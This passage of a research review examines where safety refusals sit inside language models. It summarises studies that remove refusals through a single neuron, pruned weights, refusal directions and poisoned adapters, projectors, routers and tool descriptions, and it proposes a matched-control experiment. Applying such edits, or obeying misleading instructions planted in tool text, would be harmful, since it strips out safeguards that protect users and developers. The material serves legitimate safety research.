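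Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found that most pairs of their 11 refusal directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6. Yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect, raising refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model worded its refusal. Removing the safety direction was more selective, suppressing safety refusals while the model still refused about 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities.

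A connector edit can therefore suppress safety refusals without altering a part that specialises in refusal. It only has to move later activations far enough along one of several directions, and edits in many other places could do the same.

### One neuron

The smallest edit so far involves a single neuron. A neuron in a feed-forward layer produces one number per token. The layer multiplies a fixed vector by that number and adds the result to its output, much as a rank-1 adapter does.

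In *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*, Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026) looked for a neuron that could do this in each of seven Qwen3 and Llama-3.1 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. They chose each neuron using one set of harmful requests, then held its value constant while the model answered 100 others. The average attack success rate was 91.7%, close to the 93.1% they got by removing the refusal direction from every layer. Their judge counted only coherent answers, and a separate safety classifier gave similar rates.

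Changing one neuron is a tiny edit by parameter count, but it can have a large effect on a layer's activations. The researchers reversed the neuron's sign and set it to between 3 and 35 times its average strength on harmful requests. This added almost the same large vector to every token at that layer. It also lowered the models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by an average of 8.8 percentage points. A gentler version, which scaled the change to each prompt, kept the success rate at 90.4% and reduced the MMLU loss to 0.6 points.

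The main results don't include a randomly chosen neuron held at an equally extreme value, so they can't show how unusual these neurons are. Changing single numbers in the activations that pass between layers provides a partial control. The best such change reached 45% in Llama-3.1-8B and 39% in Qwen3-8B. The choice of site evidently matters, although the numbers passed between layers differ from neurons in more than location.

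Kazemi and colleagues conclude that individual neurons control whether a model refuses. They found three neurons in Qwen3-14B that could each suppress refusals alone. This is strong evidence that refusals are easy to interrupt, but interrupting a behaviour doesn't show where it is stored. If refusing takes several steps, blocking any one of them may be enough to prevent it.

### Deleting weights

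An earlier study deleted weights instead of changing activations. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, scored each weight in two Llama-2 chat models by how much its removal should affect safe replies. For a weight w and a prediction error L, the score was

importance = average of |w · ∂L/∂w|

They calculated the same score for ordinary instructions, then deleted weights that mattered for safety but not for ordinary tasks. Deleting less than 3% of the weights raised attack success from zero to over 90%. Average accuracy on six ordinary tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% originally. Deleting the weights with the highest safety scores, without sparing those needed for ordinary tasks, also removed refusals but cut accuracy to about 35%.

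The result shows that refusals can fail without much general damage when an experimenter chooses the weights carefully. But three percent of the 7-billion-parameter model is about 200 million weights, roughly ten times as many as LLaVA-1.5's projector contains, so the result doesn't show that an equally small edit elsewhere can match an edit to the projector.

Wei and colleagues also tried to protect the safety weights by freezing them during further training. With 67% of all weights frozen, training on 100 ordinary instructions still raised attack success to 89%, compared with 94% when nothing was frozen. Freezing therefore made little difference, although the absolute rates may be too high because the judge looked only for refusal phrases. Training apparently reduced refusals by changing the unfrozen weights instead. A defence that protects only the weights that currently produce refusals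 may fail for the same reason, whether or not those weights are in a connector.

### Adding refusals without a connector

Changes to ordinary weights can also strengthen safety. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) set some rows of weight matrices to zero, without further training. They chose rows that pushed the model towards complying with harmful requests but mattered less for harmless requests and general language.

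As a control, they deleted the same number of random rows from each layer. The table shows refusals of harmful requests in Llama-3.1-8B, with the results for random deletion averaged over three draws.

| Subject | Rows deleted | Refusals, selected rows | Refusals, random rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81.4% | 27.4% |
| Crime | 2% | 92.6% | 26.4% |
| Adult content | 1% | 49.8% | 4.3% |
| Medical advice | 10% | 76.8% | 0.3% |
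| Legal advice | 10% | 56.0% | 0.5% |

The original model refused 48.8% of the hate requests, so deleting random rows made it less safe, while deleting selected rows made it safer. This is good evidence that the choice of rows mattered, not just their number or depth. Deleting the most active rows also reduced refusals. Activity was a similarly poor guide to an expert's effect in the router experiments.

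The edits that produced the new refusals also raised over-refusal on a difficult set of harmless requests from 30% to between 57% and 88%. Mathematics accuracy fell by 22 to 34 percentage points in the edits for hate and crime, and to zero at the high end of the deletions needed for medical and legal advice. Rank-1 safety adapters preserved reasoning much better, but they were trained on examples, while Eswar and colleagues only deleted weights, so the difference could reflect the method more than the location.

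Two methods of selecting rows both added refusals, yet only 3% to 6% of the rows that either method placed in its top 1% were in the top 1% for both. A developer can evidently strengthen refusals in many places, so success at a connector doesn't show that the connector is necessary.

Even 2% of this model's rows contain more than 100 million weights. All of these edits are therefore larger than the rank-1 adapter that taught a larger reasoning model to refuse, which had about 300,000 parameters. Safety training at a small site may still have an advantage, but showing this would require training other sites with the same number of parameters.

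### Detecting harm and controlling refusals

Researchers often choose where to intervene by looking for a signal that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. But the model may not use that signal when deciding whether to refuse. Suppose an activation has two numbers, which are (3, 2) for harmful requests and (0, 0) for harmless ones, and the model refuses whenever the second number is above 1. The first number perfectly separates the two kinds of request, but setting it to zero leaves (0, 2), so the model still refuses.

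*Compositional Unalignment* reports a similar separation in models that process images. The researchers studied requests that become harmful only when combined with an image, such as a question about where to warm one's hands, paired with an image of an open fire. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to handle such cases safely, then used nine methods to find directions that distinguished harmful combinations from harmless ones.

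Before any intervention, 76.2% of the model's answers on the held-out test were safe. The table shows the results of removing each direction or set of directions from the activations.

| What they removed | Detection (AUC) | Change in safe answers | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 0.68 | −10.5 points | 95% |
| Directions from the four best detectors | 0.99 or higher | −2.5 to −7.5 points | 99% |
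| Directions from two averaging methods | 0.83 | −5.0 and −11.7 points | 99% |
| Four main directions of variation | 0.80 | −24.1 points | 90% |
| Three other sets of directions | 0.67–0.87 | −26 to −45 points | 6–54% |

Removing the best detectors reduced safety less than removing random directions did. The removals that reduced safety most also badly damaged the text. Removing the four main directions of variation was a partial exception, since 90% of answers remained coherent. But in a second model, which had gone through more elaborate safety training, removing the four main directions lowered the share of safe answers by only 2.5 percentage points.

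The researchers then searched for a direction that affected the model's preference for refusing over complying. Pushing activations along this direction lowered the share of safe answers by up to 65 percentage points, while over 98% of answers remained coherent. The largest drop was in the model they had trained themselves on only 1,400 examples. After steering, 18.7% of its answers were safe, which implies a starting rate of about 83%. If the starting rate was instead the 76.2% measured in the earlier test, the drop was about 57 points.

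In this comparison, the researchers removed the detection directions but pushed activations along the causal one at a carefully chosen strength. Pushing can have a larger effect than removal, so a fairer test would push along every direction by the same amount. The random control still supports the narrower conclusion that a good detector can have little influence over refusals.

The direction also lowered safety on openly harmful text paired with harmless pictures. This suggests that refusals of both kinds of request share a mechanism inside the language model, and that changing that mechanism could affect both without altering the projector.

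Other experiments point the same way:

- In Llama-2-7B-chat, more than half of the 1,024 attention heads could separate harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. Deleting the best detectors was a worse way to remove refusals than Wei and colleagues' method.
- Activations in *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) distinguished three forms of prompt from the first layer. A signal that predicted refusal with an AUC above 0.95 appeared only at layer 31.
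- Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a direction in Gemma 2-2B that perfectly separated questions about real and invented things. Pushing activations along it made the model invent more answers instead of admitting that it didn't know.

The same part of a model can sometimes be used for both detection and control. Galeone and colleagues found one direction that both indicated and controlled whether the model put formatting marks around its output, while none of 100 random directions had that effect. The neuron that controlled refusals in Llama-3.1-8B also detected harmful prompts with an AUC of 0.969, close to the 0.975 of a dedicated safety classifier. A detector may therefore also work as a control, but only an intervention can show whether it does.

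Te Lintelo and colleagues' routing-based classifier could serve as a monitor, because ordinary software can block whatever it flags. But it isn't enough to identify which experts to repair, since an expert whose activity indicates harm may have little effect on the answer. The same caution applies to a probe on a projector's output.

### Three explanations for a connector's apparent power

A connector may have special influence because of its position. Every picture given to LLaVA passes through its projector, so one edit there can affect how the model handles all of them. If position is the main reason, an edit to the projector should change responses to pictures much more than an edit of the same size in most other places, and should barely change responses to typed requests. The projector in *ProjLens* fits the second prediction because text doesn't pass through it, but the study had no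 matched control to test the first.

A connector's position in a system doesn't guarantee that it controls safety. Every token in a mixture-of-experts model passes through routers, yet Zhang and colleagues removed refusals by training experts while keeping the routers frozen. Position matters more clearly for a tool interface, where ordinary code can enforce limits regardless of what the model writes.

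Another possibility is that safety training is shallow throughout the model. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* popularised one version of this idea in 2024. As summarised in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), it found that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a response. An edit that makes the model begin by agreeing may therefore lead it to continue with a harmful answer. Several attacks on connectors target the opening words of the response, including the backdoor in JailbreakLoRA and the text that RouteHijack uses to steer experts.

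If shallow safety training is the main reason, well-chosen edits elsewhere should work about as well as edits to connectors, and deeper safety training should make the model resist both. The single-neuron and refusal-direction experiments support the first prediction for edits that remove refusals. The choice of edit still matters, since random controls in several studies had much smaller effects.

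Safety training can reach deeper than the first few tokens of a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* reports that, averaged over three models, training in stages suppressed unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did. Staged training also made the models more resistant to attacks that bypass the opening tokens. Repeating an adapter or router attack on these models would test whether shallow safety training also explains why those attacks work.

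The third explanation is that outsiders can replace connectors easily. If so, connectors could be dangerous even if edits to them were no more powerful than edits elsewhere. Attacks should be most common where people install connectors from strangers, and checking where a connector came from should reduce attacks even if the model doesn't change.

Ease of replacement explains much of the practical difference between a poisoned adapter, which can reach a developer who wanted a safe model, and the single-neuron edit, which requires control over the running model. But ease of replacement doesn't show whether a small change to a connector affects safety more than an equally small change elsewhere.

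### What the existing controls compare

The three explanations can all be true at once, and telling them apart requires matched controls. For each module, the table lists the comparisons in the studies that come closest to matched controls.

| Module | Access needed to change it | Matched control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | The weights, or an adapter file that someone else installs | Partial: Xue and Mirzasoleiman put equal numbers of adapter parameters in different layers | Middle layers gave a better balance of safety and reasoning than earlier or later ones |
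| Projector | The weights, or a projector that someone else installs | None in *ProjLens*; Wang and colleagues compared a poisoned connector with a clean one, not with an equal edit elsewhere | Poisoning through pictures raised success by 18 points for pictures and under 1 point for sound or text |
| Router | Control of the running model; text gives weaker influence | Yes: Siddiky and colleagues matched the number of experts, their traffic and their layers in separate tests | Sensitive experts usually affected refusals more than the controls |
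| Tool interface | The ability to write a tool's description or results | Partial: Maloyan and Namiot sent the same attacks through MCP and a direct connection | Attack success was 52.8% with MCP and 26.4% without, in 2024 models |

These comparisons mostly show which version of a connector matters, such as which expert or which tool protocol. They don't compare a change to a connector with an equally large change to a different kind of component.

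Adapters are also harder to assess because an adapter is a way of making a change, not a fixed place in the model. Wei and colleagues note that their low-rank deletions could take the form of a LoRA update. Asking whether adapters are special therefore combines two questions: whether low-rank changes are especially effective, and whether some matrices are especially good places to make them. Ponkshe and colleagues' comparison with random directions is relevant to the first question, but it suggests general influence over behaviour more than a special link to safety.

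### The missing experiment

A direct test would separately train the same number of parameters in three places in one model: a connector, a random selection of weights, and the best site outside the connector. For a projector, the experimenter could train one million of its parameters and compare the effect with that of training one million elsewhere in the language model. Every version would use the same examples and amount of training. The search for the best site would need its own set of requests, and the experimenter would have to search equally hard within the connector, because the more thoroughly searched option would otherwise have an unfair advantage.

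Equal parameter counts don't guarantee equally large changes, as the single-neuron experiment shows. The experimenter would therefore also need to match the effect on ordinary inputs, for example with

size of change = average of ‖h_after − h_before‖ / ‖h_before‖

where h is the activation at the same later layer for the same harmless prompt. If the connector edit had a size of 0.10 and another edit had a size of 0.30, the experimenter would scale one of them before comparing refusals. Repeating the test at several sizes would show whether the answer depends on the chosen strength.

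The experiment would have to measure both how many refusals each edit removes from a safe model and how many it adds to a version that rarely refuses. The best place to remove refusals may be a poor place to add them, because blocking one step can stop a process that needs several steps to work. To measure fragility separately from leverage, the experimenter could then apply the same further training to each version with added refusals and see which loses them first.

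Comparing the projector only with random weights could be misleading. Suppose editing the projector lowered the refusal rate by 40 percentage points, editing random weights lowered it by 5, and editing the best other site lowered it by 38. The projector edit would have eight times the effect of the random edit, but only about 5% more effect than the edit to the best other site. The test would also need to measure over-refusal, ordinary abilities and the quality of harmful answers, using both text-only requests and requests with pictures.

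Tool descriptions have no parameters, so they would need a different version of the test. An experimenter could place the same misleading instruction in a tool description, a tool result and an ordinary document, at the same length and distance from the user's request. Any difference in the model's behavior would then come from how it treats text in each of those places.

If position explains a projector's power, changing the projector should remove refusals more effectively than an equally small change at the best other site when requests arrive as pictures, but not when they are typed. If shallow safety training explains it, the two changes should be about equally effective, and both should become less effective after deeper training. Neither result would rule out a third explanation, that projectors are easy to replace. Testing that explanation requires records of real attacks that show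 which parts the attackers supplied and whether the victims had checked where those parts came from.
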